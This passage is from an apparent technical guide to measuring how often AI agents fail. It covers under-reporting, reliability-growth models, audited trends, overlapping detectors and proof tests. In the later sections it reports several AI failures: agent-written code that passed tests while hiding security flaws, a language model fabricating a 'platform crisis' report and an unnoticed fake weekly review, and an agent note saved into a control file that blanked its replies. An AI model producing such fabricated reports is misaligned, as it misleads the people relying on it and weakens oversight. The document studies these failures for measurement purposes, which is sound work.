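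When users report some kinds of failure more often than others, report counts can hide differences in failure rates. In an ordinary week, the example agent fails on 4,000 of 800,000 messaging runs and 6,000 of 200,000 calendar edits. Suppose users report one messaging failure in 10, because the recipient replies in confusion, but only one calendar failure in 60. The developer receives 400 reports about messages and 100 about the calendar. That is one report per 2,000 runs for each task, even though calendar edits fail six times as often.

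In January, when calendar edits rise to 40% of runs, the agent fails 3,000 times on messaging and 12,000 times on calendar edits. Users file 300 reports about the messaging failures and 200 about the calendar failures. The total is still 500 reports, although failures have risen from 10,000 to 15,000.

ρ also changes over time, so a trend in reports can reflect changes in users' behavior as well as in the agent's. A calendar error may surface weeks after the run, and if only half of the eventual reports have arrived when the developer counts them, the estimated failure rate of a new release will be half what it should be. Publicity or a new reporting channel can raise the count even if the product hasn't changed. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* links a rise in European drug reports mainly to nonserious reports from patients and other non-professionals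 after legal changes took effect in 2012.

### Asking randomly chosen users

A developer can measure part of ρ with a follow-up survey. The developer selects runs at random, whether or not anyone complained, and asks each user soon after the run whether the agent did what they wanted. For each failure a user describes, staff check the records for an earlier report. Given the 1981 crash survey, this is safer than asking users whether they reported the failure. Staff count only reports that arrived before the survey, because the survey itself may prompt people to complain.

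Suppose 10,000 users answer the survey, each about one run. At a θ of 1%, about 100 of those runs failed. If users noticed 40 of them and reported 5, the survey gives a reporting probability of 5/40, or 12.5%. Dividing the 500 weekly reports by 12.5% gives an estimate of 4,000 failures, or a θ of 0.4%, but the true number of failures is 10,000.

The survey missed the 60 failures that nobody noticed. The reporting probability is the chance that a user notices a failure multiplied by the chance that they report it once noticed, which here is 40% × 12.5% = 5%. The survey measures only the second factor because users cannot describe errors they never saw. Showing them the resulting message or calendar entry would reveal some of these errors, but not a false statement that they still believe.

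Even a large survey would give only a rough estimate of the share of noticed failures that users report. With 5 reports among 40 noticed failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 27%. If only 15% of users answered, as in the crash interviews, the developer would need to invite about 66,000 people, and those who had noticed a problem might be more likely to respond. The survey gives a more precise estimate of the rate of noticed failures, without using reports. That rate is 40 in 10,000 runs, or 0.4%, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Counting unnoticed failures requires someone to examine runs whose users saw nothing wrong.

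### Discovering failures and setting a minimum

Reports are still a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* page describes the US system's purpose as quickly detecting unusual or unexpected patterns. When one appears, officials investigate it with other systems that depend less on voluntary reports. An agent developer can do the same. If three confirmed reports describe the agent messaging former colleagues after a contact list syncs, the developer has enough evidence to start looking for the fault, even though the reports are little help in estimating how often it occurs.

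Confirmed reports also set a minimum for the failure rate, provided that staff remove duplicates and match each report to the right release. The example agent's minimum is 0.05%, or about 0.046% after allowing for chance at 95% confidence. If the developer had promised to withdraw any release that fails in more than 0.03% of runs, the reports would be reason enough to withdraw this one. If the limit were 2%, the decision would depend on whether users report more or less than 2.5% of failures, which the developer cannot learn from the reports.

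## Fitting reliability-growth models to field failures

Reliability-growth models describe how failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults. Developers use them to estimate the current failure rate and to predict when it will reach a target. A count of user reports is not enough to determine the failure rate. A trend fitted to those reports is trustworthy only if the reporting probability ρ stays constant, and developers cannot tell from the reports whether it does.

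### Where the models come from

The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces reliability-growth models to observations that Duane published in 1964 on test programs for complex aircraft accessories. In these programs, engineers run the equipment until it fails, work out why, change the design and resume testing. Duane found that the cumulative failure rate, plotted against cumulative test hours on logarithmic scales, fell in a nearly straight line. Engineers now use growth models to plan tests, track progress and project reliability beyond the tests they have run.

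The two best-known models treat failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Failures arrive at random, the numbers in separate intervals are independent, and the average rate, called the intensity, can change over time. The mean function m(t) gives the expected number of failures by time t, and the intensity is its slope.

### Goel-Okumoto

Goel and Okumoto proposed their model for software in 1979. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, sets out the derivation. The software starts with a fixed stock of faults. Each one causes a single failure, after which engineers remove it at once and introduce no others. The intensity is therefore proportional to the number of failures still to come, so m′(t) = b(a − m(t)). With no failures at time zero, the solution is

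m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures expected if use continued forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. Suppose a is 10,000 and b is 0.05 per million runs. The failure intensity starts at a × b, or 500 failures per million runs. After 20 million runs it has dropped to 184 per million, and about 3,700 more failures are expected.

Analysts usually have failure counts for each week rather than exact failure times. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fits the weekly counts, not the running totals, because running totals are not independent of one another. For any trial value of b, the best a is the total number of failures divided by 1 − exp(−bT), where T is the total time observed. A computer then searches for the b that makes the weekly counts most probable. If the counts do not decline, b shrinks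 toward zero and a grows without limit, so the fit gives no meaningful estimates.

### Crow-AMSAA

The Crow-AMSAA model, named after Larry Crow and the US Army's systems analysis agency, turns Duane's straight line into a Poisson process with intensity

λβt^(β−1)

The expected number of failures by time t is λt^β, where λ is the number expected in the first unit of time. Failures become rarer over time if β is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant, which ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* calls the "no growth" case. According to *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, 1 − β is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in industrial improvement programs. With time measured in millions of runs, λ at 500 and β at 0.5, the model predicts 500 failures in the first million runs and 1,000 in the first four million. In this example, the failure rate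 halves each time the number of runs quadruples.

If n failures occur at times t₁ to tₙ in a test that stops at time T, the maximum-likelihood estimates, which make the observed data most probable, are

β = n / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tₙ)] and λ = n / T^β

When failures are spread evenly, the logarithms average about 1, so β is also about 1. When failures bunch near the start, the logarithms are larger and β is smaller. According to ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model*, this estimate of β runs too high, mainly in small samples. On average, it is too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 11% with ten failures and 0.2% with 500. For an agent with hundreds of reports a week, other problems matter more than this bias.

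Goel-Okumoto implies that failures will eventually run out, while Crow-AMSAA implies that they continue forever at an ever-lower rate. Real products may follow neither pattern. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA report, examined 14 data sets. Nine showed reliability growth followed by a substantial final failure rate, and four showed no growth. Extending either curve past the point where improvement stops gives a failure rate that is too low.

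### Counting runs instead of days

The t in these formulas should measure use. Engineers count operating hours for equipment that runs continuously, and the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* counts missions or launches for items used once, such as missiles. The natural equivalent for an agent is the number of runs.

Fitting a reliability-growth model to calendar time gives the wrong answer whenever the number of users changes. Suppose an agent's failure rate per run is constant but its user base grows steadily from zero, so that it makes twice as many runs in week 20 as in week 10. Cumulative runs and failures then both grow with the square of the number of weeks. A Crow-AMSAA model fitted to weeks gives a β of 2, which indicates a rapidly worsening product, while the same model fitted to runs gives the correct value of 1.

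Growth in sales can also hide an improvement in reliability. *Reliability Growth in Software Products* (Jalote and Murphy, 2004) gives sales and failure figures for a commercial programming environment. Customers reported 367 failures in the first month and 1,058 in the eleventh, but the number of copies sold rose from 4,618 to 79,733, so monthly failures per copy fell from 0.079 to 0.013. Copies sold are only a rough measure of use, since some are never opened and others run all day. A developer who collects the number of runs, even without their content, has a better measure.

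### How under-reporting changes the curve

If users report each failure with a constant probability ρ, thinning multiplies the intensity by ρ at every moment. The mean function for reports is then

ρ × m(t) = (ρa)(1 − exp(−bt)) for Goel-Okumoto, and (ρλ)t^β for Crow-AMSAA.

If users report a constant fraction ρ of failures, the fitted shape, b or β, is unaffected, but the fitted level, a or λ, is the true level multiplied by ρ. In the earlier example, if the 10,000 expected failures were really expected reports and users reported 5% of failures, a would be 200,000, and about 74,000 failures would remain after 20 million runs instead of 3,700. Jalote and Murphy make the same point about calls to a support line. Trends and ratios hold whatever percentage of failures people report, provided it stays about the same, but absolute numbers depend on the percentage chosen.

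Under-reporting also changes what the parameters mean. Goel-Okumoto assumes that engineers fix a fault after its first failure, but they cannot fix one they have not heard about. At a ρ of 5%, a fault causes 20 failures on average by the time someone reports one. An agent with 500 such faults would cause 10,000 failures, of which the developer would count 500. The formula still describes the average number of reports, but b is now the rate at which each fault produces a report. A low b could mean that faults rarely cause failures or that users rarely report them.

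The trend is unreliable if ρ changes. Suppose the example agent's failure rate stays at 1%, or 10,000 failures a week, but ρ falls from 5% to 2.5% over ten weeks because users learn that complaining achieves nothing. Weekly reports fall from 500 to 250. If ρ falls by the same proportion each week, the expected reports follow a Goel-Okumoto curve exactly, with b at about 0.069 per million runs and a at about 7,200.

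A developer who kept using an old measurement of ρ, 5%, would conclude that failures had halved to 5,000 a week. The developer would then extend the curve and expect fewer than 1,000 a week by week 34, a failure rate below 0.1%. The true number would still be 10,000 a week. No test of fit could reveal the mistake, because the curve fits the data. If ρ fell as a power of cumulative runs instead, Crow-AMSAA would fit just as well. A rise in ρ can also hide a real improvement.

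### Improvement without repair

Even a real fall in failures may have nothing to do with repairs. Jalote and Murphy's programming environment had no new version during the eleven months, and they cite informal estimates that fewer than 1% of users install patches. They attribute the decline to users, who learn to avoid whatever causes failures and update the drivers and other software that the product depends on. Their model gives each copy a failure rate of

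λ₀αⁱ + λ_f

in the i-th month after purchase, counting from zero. The first term is an early excess that shrinks by a factor of α each month, and λ_f is the steady rate that remains. For the programming environment, they estimated an excess of 0.04 failures a month, an α of 0.4 and a steady rate of 0.008. The average across all copies in the second month was nearly six times the steady rate, because so many owners were new. The model fitted less well for two more complex products, with average errors of about 16% and 29%.

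An agent's users probably learn in the same way. Someone whose agent keeps confusing two people named Anna may start typing surnames. That lowers θ only among experienced users, so an influx of new users would raise it again.

However, Jalote and Murphy's data can't show how much of the decline was real. They counted failures from calls to product support and assumed that customers reported a fixed percentage of them. A customer who already knows the workaround has little reason to call when the failure recurs. If that percentage, ρ, falls as customers gain experience, the same curve appears even though each customer has as many failures as before.

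### How little a fitted shape proves

Even if ρ were constant and the developer had a record of every failure, the shape of the fitted curve would be weaker evidence than it looks. In November 2026, Huynh separated three claims that are easy to confuse: that a growth model is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape over a stated period, and that the underlying failure process has that shape.

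Huynh's main example is a published IBM history of 46 failures over 21 days. Huynh fitted a model to the first 14 days, and within those days the curve has no inflection because failures only speed up. Extended to day 21, the same curve has an inflection at about day 14.6, where failures start slowing down. The predicted slowdown therefore lies entirely outside the data used for the fit. The forecast for the last seven days was tolerable, at 19.1 failures against the 16 that occurred.

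Huynh then simulated 1,000 failure histories with known shapes, averaging 100 or 500 failures each. In 355 of them, the fitted curve had the wrong number of inflections. Huynh also tested a procedure meant to report every number of inflections compatible with the data. For 200 histories whose inflection lay close to the end of the observed period, the procedure reported a single number only 22 times, and that number was wrong in 11 of those cases.

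These error rates apply to one procedure and to histories that Huynh chose to be difficult, so they do not describe growth models in general. But developers care most about the difficult case, an inflection near the end of the data, because they want to know whether failures have just begun to slow down. Huynh's simulated histories were also complete, whereas in user reports an apparent slowdown in failures may be a slowdown in reporting.

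### Whether agents fit the assumptions

Both growth models were built for products that engineers repair as failures come in. A small agent's weights and software stay fixed within a release, so any decline in its reported failure rate during that time must come from users, their tasks, their phones or their reporting. The rate can also rise within a release, as it does when memory files become corrupted.

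Retraining the model between releases also breaks the assumption that faults can be repaired separately. When an engineer corrects a faulty date parser, one fault disappears and the others remain unchanged. Retraining on failed calendar edits changes parameters that every task uses, so it can improve calendar edits while making messaging worse. Some growth models allow for repairs that fail or create a new fault, but they still treat faults as separate items.

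Yim found signs of this problem in seven years of outages at machine-learning services used on billions of devices. Developers update such services continually, which adds faults as well as removing them, so there is no fixed set of faults to eliminate. Yim compared 56 standard distributions with the outage data. The two that fitted best overall each needed two parameters, and the exponential distribution used in the simplest growth models was not among the ten best. This comparison is less convincing than the argument about continual updates, because a uniform distribution was also compatible with the weekly and monthly data, and some outages come from operational mistakes rather than faults in the code.

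Yim then abandoned modeling repair and forecast monthly outages directly. A pretrained forecasting model's average error was only 1.3% lower than that of a six-month moving average. An agent developer could forecast reports this way to plan support staffing, but could not use the forecast to estimate how many failures occur.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. *Track Reliability Growth of Developed Software* (1999) advises developers who see failures rising during tests to check whether the system or the mix of tests has changed. In the field, users choose the mix, so a growth model fitted across the example agent's January rise in calendar edits would make the agent appear to be getting worse. Fitting each task type separately, or reweighting every period to the same operational profile, removes this effect.

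An agent is more than its weights, and developers also repair its prompts, tool definitions, permission checks and memory handling, often one fault at a time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats retraining as a repair too, to be judged by comparing failures before and after. These repairs are a reasonable basis for applying growth models to agents, as long as t advances from one release to the next and the failure counts are sound. The same paper notes that no public field log yet records agents' failures together with how much the agents were used, so nobody has tested the approach on real deployments.

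### A growth curve inside a single run

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that applies reliability mathematics to what happens within an agent's run, without counting repairs. Software takes traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work, and describes each step by features such as the tool used, any error code and whether the step was a retry. It then groups similar steps into states such as "plan," "tool call" and "retry."

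The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. TraceToChain counts how often each state leads to each other state and converts the counts into probabilities. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between working states and s holds the probabilities of going straight to success, the chance of success within d steps is

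R(d) = start × (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) × s

where "start" picks out the first state and I is the identity matrix. Each term covers runs that work for a certain number of steps and then succeed. A developer could use the formula to estimate what a larger step limit would gain without running the tests again.

The method includes two checks. The first compares the predicted and observed times to success, and the second tests whether a chain in which each step depends on the previous two would fit better. The second check rejected the fit in all 15 simulated sets of traces with this two-step dependence, while the first detected no problem in any of them.

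The main test fitted TraceToChain to 200 traces from each of seven simulated agent frameworks and compared its predictions with another 200. The largest gap between predicted and observed R(d) was 0.053, and the median across frameworks was 0.048. The traces came from artificial Markov chains with added noise, so the test shows that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. An error of up to 5.3 percentage points is also too large for an agent that fails in 1% of runs.

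The method also adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so no probability is zero. With five states and 200 runs without a failure, those additions alone would produce an estimated failure rate of roughly 2%.

Silent failures are a more basic obstacle, because every finished trace needs a known outcome. If the developer labels a run as failed only when a user reports it, they will enter the example agent's silent failures into the chain as successes. Given enough traces, the estimated success rate would be about 99.95% instead of 99%, and both checks could still pass.

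*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also derives the Goel-Okumoto formula as a limiting case, but for success within a single run. The derivation assumes that the chain has one working state, that success at any one step is unlikely, and that failure is much less likely still. The chance that the run has succeeded by step t then approaches 1 − exp(−bt), which is the Goel-Okumoto formula with a = 1. This curve rises because the agent is finishing its task, so it can't show reliability growth, which comes from developers removing faults from one release to the next.

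### Fitting a trend to audited failures

A growth model is on firmer ground when the failures come from an audit, in which graders check runs chosen at random from each release. The count then no longer depends on users' willingness to report. The simplest useful model lets the failure rate change by a constant percentage per release:

log(expected failures) = log(runs audited) + α + γ × release number

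The first term adjusts for the number of runs, so releases with larger audits do not appear worse. A negative γ means improvement. Suppose the developer of the example agent audits 4,000 runs from each of five releases that differ only in their prompts and tools:

| Release | Failures in 4,000 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 34 | 0.85% |
| 3 | 29 | 0.73% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.63% |
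| 5 | 21 | 0.53% |

The fitted failure rate falls by 15% per release, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 24%. This is good evidence of improvement, but the rate of improvement is still quite uncertain even with 20,000 graded runs.

The interval assumes that the counts vary no more than a Poisson process allows. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* shows how much this assumption can matter, with data from 479 occasions when self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. It fits a model of the same form, with miles in place of runs and months in place of releases. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's fell by 2%, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as the Poisson model allows, and after correcting for this, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. These events are also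 an imperfect measure of safety, because a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

Agent failures may cluster in the same way, for instance when several audited runs come from one phone with a corrupted memory file. If clustering doubled the variance in the five audits, the interval would run from a 28% fall per release to a 0.4% rise, and the evidence of improvement would be marginal. Auditing at most one run per phone reduces this clustering.

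The trend in audited failure rates also shows whether reports can be trusted between audits. Suppose reports fall from 500 per million runs in release 1 to 250 in release 5, while the audited failure rate falls from 1% to 0.52%. The share of failures reported, ρ, is then 5% at the start and 4.8% at the end, so the fall in reports reflects a real improvement. If the audits had found a 1% failure rate both times, the same fall would mean that ρ had halved.

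The trend is a poor guide to release 6 if that release contains a retrained model. The five audits cover repairs to prompts and tools around one set of weights, and new weights can bring back old failures or introduce new ones. The developer should then start a new trend, with an audit of release 6 as its first point.

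## Measuring what the detectors miss

A detector is any automatic check that flags some runs as possible failures. One detector for the example agent might compare the recipient of each message with the name in the request, and another might compare the calendar after a run with what the agent told the user. Staff then confirm or reject each flag. Detectors find failures that users never report, but they also miss some, and a list of confirmed failures does not show how many. Biologists, software testers and safety engineers have had to estimate how many animals, bugs and pieces of broken equipment they missed, and their methods also apply to agents.

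### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. For an agent, each detector's list of failures serves as one catch.

Suppose two detectors check the same 100,000 runs of the example agent. Detector A finds 300 true failures, detector B finds 200, and 60 are on both lists. A therefore caught 60 of B's 200 failures, or 30%. If A catches 30% of all failures, its 300 imply a total of 1,000. In general,

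N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector found and m is the number that both found. Together the detectors found 440 different failures, so they missed about 560. The estimated θ is 1%, which is the true rate. A standard correction for small counts changes the estimate from 1,000 to 991, with a 95% confidence interval of about 810 to 1,170.

The formula assumes that A is as likely to catch a failure that B caught as one that B missed. In practice, both detectors tend to find the easy errors. Imagine that 500 of the 1,000 failures are easy and 500 are hard. A catches 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and B catches 36% and 4%. They still find 300 and 200 failures, but they now share 92, and the estimate drops to 652. Detectors that specialize in different errors make the estimate too high. If A is best at messages and B at calendar edits, they might share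 only 20 failures, which would give an estimate of 3,000.

Failures that neither detector can find don't affect the estimate. If the agent messaged the wrong Anna in another 1,000 runs, and the logs showed no sign of it, the detectors would still find 300 and 200 failures with 60 in common. The estimate would still be 1,000, but the true number would be 2,000.

A developer can't detect these problems from the lists, because the lists contain no failures that both detectors missed. But the developer can calculate how much the estimate depends on the assumption that the detectors work independently. The odds ratio compares B's odds of catching a failure that A caught with its odds of catching one that A missed. If the detectors are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the estimate of missed failures is 240 × 140 / 60 = 560, where 240 is the number that only A found, 140 the number that only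 B found, and 60 the number that both found. For any other odds ratio, the developer multiplies 560 by that ratio. A range of 1 to 2 gives a total of 1,000 to 1,560 failures, or a θ of 1% to 1.56%. That range would have been too narrow for the example with easy and hard errors, where the odds ratio is 2.4.

### Why the detectors should work differently

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on missing log entries instead of failures. Software replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the components that delivered the logs. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them left no trace in any of three records. Two of the records were logs that passed through the interrupted components, and the third was the end state of the environment.

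With the two logs alone, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was 54 actions too low on average, because each outage hit both logs at once. With the end state added, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting all of those as misses lowers the rate to 90%.

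The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the end state could not show. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that developers have to check the assumptions by reviewing how the system is built, for example by identifying which records pass through the same component.

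For the example agent, a detector that reads the log is therefore best paired with one that inspects the calendar. Two language models that read the same log may well miss the same errors. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent frameworks to write or repair code, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available tests but contained a security flaw. Different frameworks made similar mistakes, and reviewer agents did not stop them. All seven frameworks used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the study does not show whether a reviewer based on another model would have done better.

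### Chao's lower bound

A developer with at least five detectors can calculate a lower bound that allows some failures to be harder to catch than others. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived the formula

N ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

The bound is S + f₁² / (2f₂), where S is the number of different failures found, f₁ is the number found by exactly one detector, and f₂ is the number found by exactly two. If six detectors find 440 different failures, with 300 found by exactly one detector and 90 by exactly two, the bound is 440 + 300² / (2 × 90) = 940.

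The second term estimates f₀, the number of failures that no detector caught. Suppose the number of detectors that catch a failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The probabilities that zero, one or two detectors catch it are e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and (μ²/2)e^(−μ). If μ is the same for every failure, f₀ equals f₁² / (2f₂) on average. If μ varies, f₀ is larger, because the failures that are hardest to detect add mostly to f₀. Failures that no detector can catch add only to f₀, so the lower bound is still valid but may be far below the true total.

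Chao tested the formula on data from an experiment in which biologists penned 135 wild rabbits and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 of the rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. Two methods that assumed all rabbits were equally easy to catch gave totals of 96 and 97. Chao's formula gave 134, with a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 181. Its estimates were less precise for 14 samples of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, ranging from 253 to 691. The formula gives a lower bound only on average, so an estimate from a single sample can be well above the true total.

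The bound can also be systematically too high. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden show in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (2019) that the formula can greatly overestimate the total when too many items turn up exactly once. False alarms mistaken for failures add to the items found once, since two detectors rarely raise the same false alarm. If staff had wrongly confirmed 60 of the 300 failures that only one detector found, the bound should have been 380 + 240² / 180 = 700 instead of 940. Specialized detectors also produce too many items found only once.

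### Experience from software inspection

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) traces the use of capture-recapture in software inspections to 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately. The team uses the overlap between their lists of defects to estimate how many defects remain, and can then decide whether to inspect the document again.

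Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, checked such estimates against requirements documents whose defects they already knew. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more, they recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, summed up the published evaluations by calling the estimates "far too unreliable." Two years later, Ahrefors and colleagues found that researchers had mostly evaluated models and that the field still lacked experience using them in practice.

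Chance matters less for an agent developer than for these inspectors, because an agent can produce thousands of failures, whereas two of the inspected documents contained only 27 and 29 defects. But more failures don't correct the bias that arises when detectors find the same easy errors.

### Planted errors

A developer can measure a detector's sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags, by planting errors in the records of correct runs. If the developer changes a recipient or a date in each of 200 records and detector A flags 50 of them, A's estimated sensitivity is 25%. Dividing the 300 natural failures that A found by 0.25 gives an estimate of 1,200 failures in the 100,000 runs, or a θ of 1.2%. With only 200 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 20% to 31%, which corresponds to roughly 950 to 1,540 failures.

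This calculation is valid only if planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. Briand and colleagues trace the method to Mills, who added artificial defects to programs before testing. They also cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find. If detector A catches 25% of planted errors but only 10% of natural ones, the estimate from its 300 catches should be 3,000 failures, not 1,200. Copying past failures makes planted errors more realistic, but the developer can copy only failures that somebody noticed, and those may be easier to catch.

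Planted tasks partly avoid this problem. A planted task is one with a known right answer, such as moving a specific appointment to a specific day in a test account. The agent makes its own mistakes on these tasks, so the developer does not have to invent any. But mistakes are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, 5,000 planted tasks produce about 50 failures. If the detector catches 10 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 20%, with an interval of 11% to 33%. The tasks also have to resemble what users ask for, including vague requests, which are hard to plant because they have no obvious right answer.

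Even a few planted errors can reveal a detector that doesn't work at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system whose operator tested each new check by deliberately causing the problem it was meant to catch. When one new check failed to respond, an investigation found that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

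Wu's system eventually caught all 16 problems in a planted test, but only after the operator added checks for the ones it first missed. Ten of the 16 were copies of known incidents. When Wu reviewed 15 real incidents, the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. That result overstates the weakness of the checks, because a problem they had caught would not have become an incident, but it still shows that success on known errors is a poor predictor of success on new ones.

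### The chance of a new kind of failure

Before release, a developer may care less about the number of missed failures than about whether the next one will be a surprise. Good-Turing estimation puts the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at

f₁ / n

where n is the number of failures found and f₁ is now the number of kinds seen exactly once. If staff sort detector A's 300 failures into kinds and 24 kinds have only one example, the chance is 24 / 300, or 8%. The reasoning is that if staff set aside each failure in turn and compared it with the other 299, it would look new in exactly 24 cases.

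The estimate depends on how finely staff divide the kinds. *Messaged the wrong Anna* and *messaged the wrong Sam* could be one kind or two, and splitting them raises f₁. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes this effect when software fails to group paraphrases. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of kinds. For 300 failures at 95% confidence, the bound is about 30 percentage points either way.

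Software testers use the method to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal new behavior. For an agent, the inputs should instead follow the operational profile, because the developer wants to know what users will encounter.

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough is likely to stop on a lucky day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound that allows for this. For each candidate probability u that a run shows a new kind of failure, the method makes an imaginary series of bets, starting with one unit of money. After each run, it multiplies the money by

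1 + s(u − x)

where x is 1 if the run showed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and s sets the size of the bet. If the true probability is u or more, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. When it does reach 20, the developer can rule out u at 95% confidence. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified the failures in these sessions, and software had grouped them into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of further sessions would show a new kind of failure. A variant that relied mainly on a cheap, imperfect grader needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

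Neither method can account for kinds of failure that the detectors and graders never recognize. In the example, the 8% is the chance that the next failure *detector A finds* will be new. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does, so a very rare kind could still do enormous harm.

### Proof tests for persistent faults

Some safety equipment, such as fire pumps and pressure-relief valves, stands idle until an emergency. A pump can seize up in March without anyone noticing until a fire in June. Safety engineers therefore run the pump at regular intervals, which is called proof testing, and repair it if it fails.

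Let λ be the rate at which working units develop faults, and τ the time between tests. If each test finds every fault and engineers repair it at once, the chance that a unit is faulty at time t after a test is 1 − exp(−λt). When λt is small, this is approximately λt. The faulty share therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero after one test to λτ just before the next, and its average is

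(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

This fits persistent faults such as the corrupted memory files in the earlier example, which appeared at a rate of 0.001 per phone per week. If the developer checks and repairs the files every ten weeks, the average share of faulty phones is 0.001 × 10 / 2, or 0.5%. Because a faulty phone fails on every run, these faults add half a percentage point to θ, or about 5,000 failed runs a week, and checking every five weeks would halve that.

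The software could check the agent with a planted task, such as looking up several contacts without sending anything, and compare the answers with the phone's contact list. The results also give an estimate of λ. If 1,000 of 100,000 phones fail a ten-week check, λ is about 0.001 per week.

Faults that the check misses accumulate, however. Suppose the check detects 80% of corrupted files and the rest stay corrupted until the developer rebuilds every file at the end of the year. The detectable faults affect 0.4% of phones on average (0.8 × 0.5%). The undetectable ones affect about 0.5% (0.2 × 0.001 × 52 / 2), even though they make up only a fifth of new faults. More frequent checks would reduce only the detectable faults' share.

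Proof tests do not work for errors that occur at random. If every run has an independent 1% chance of failure, a phone that passes a test is just as likely to fail on its next run as one that failed, and there is nothing to repair. One test run on each of 100,000 phones would still produce about 1,000 failures. A developer who mistook these for persistent faults and used the ten-week formula would estimate an average failure rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. The developer could tell the two apart by retesting the phones that failed. Phones with a persistent fault would fail again, but only about 1% of those with random errors would.

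### Twenty-two incidents in one system

Wu's June 2026 study shows how long hidden faults can last. It covers a system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. The system is not a small agent, since its main model has 235 billion parameters, but it does similar personal-assistant work. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic indicator showed the system was healthy.

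| Cause | Incidents | Time hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | Hours to weeks | A command missing from macOS made a protective script report tools as unavailable |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Days | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Errors lost or stripped of detail | 5 | Hours to days | A daily digest failed twice, and the alert no longer contained the cause |
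| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | Hours to days | A model turned error messages into a report on an invented "platform crisis" |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostics | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups failed because macOS denied access to the drive |

The times for each class are approximate. Wu gives hours to days for fabrication, for instance, but says that one fabricated weekly review went unnoticed for weeks. Across all incidents, failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour incident began when the agent saved a note in a file that the system used for control instructions. From then on, the software removed all the content from every reply to the user.

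A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing problems such as a missing or shallow-looking digest. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. Some problems appeared only when code ran on the actual Mac, and a language model that reviewed the previous day's output found others, including two bugs in itself. In the 60-day backup failure, macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. The operator finally found the cause in the operating system's log.

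Many of these faults persisted until someone repaired them, so proof tests would have suited them. An hourly test message would probably have exposed the missing replies within an hour, and a weekly attempt to restore a file would probably have exposed the failed backups within a week. The operator did start something similar, spending half an hour each week reading the output as a user would, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

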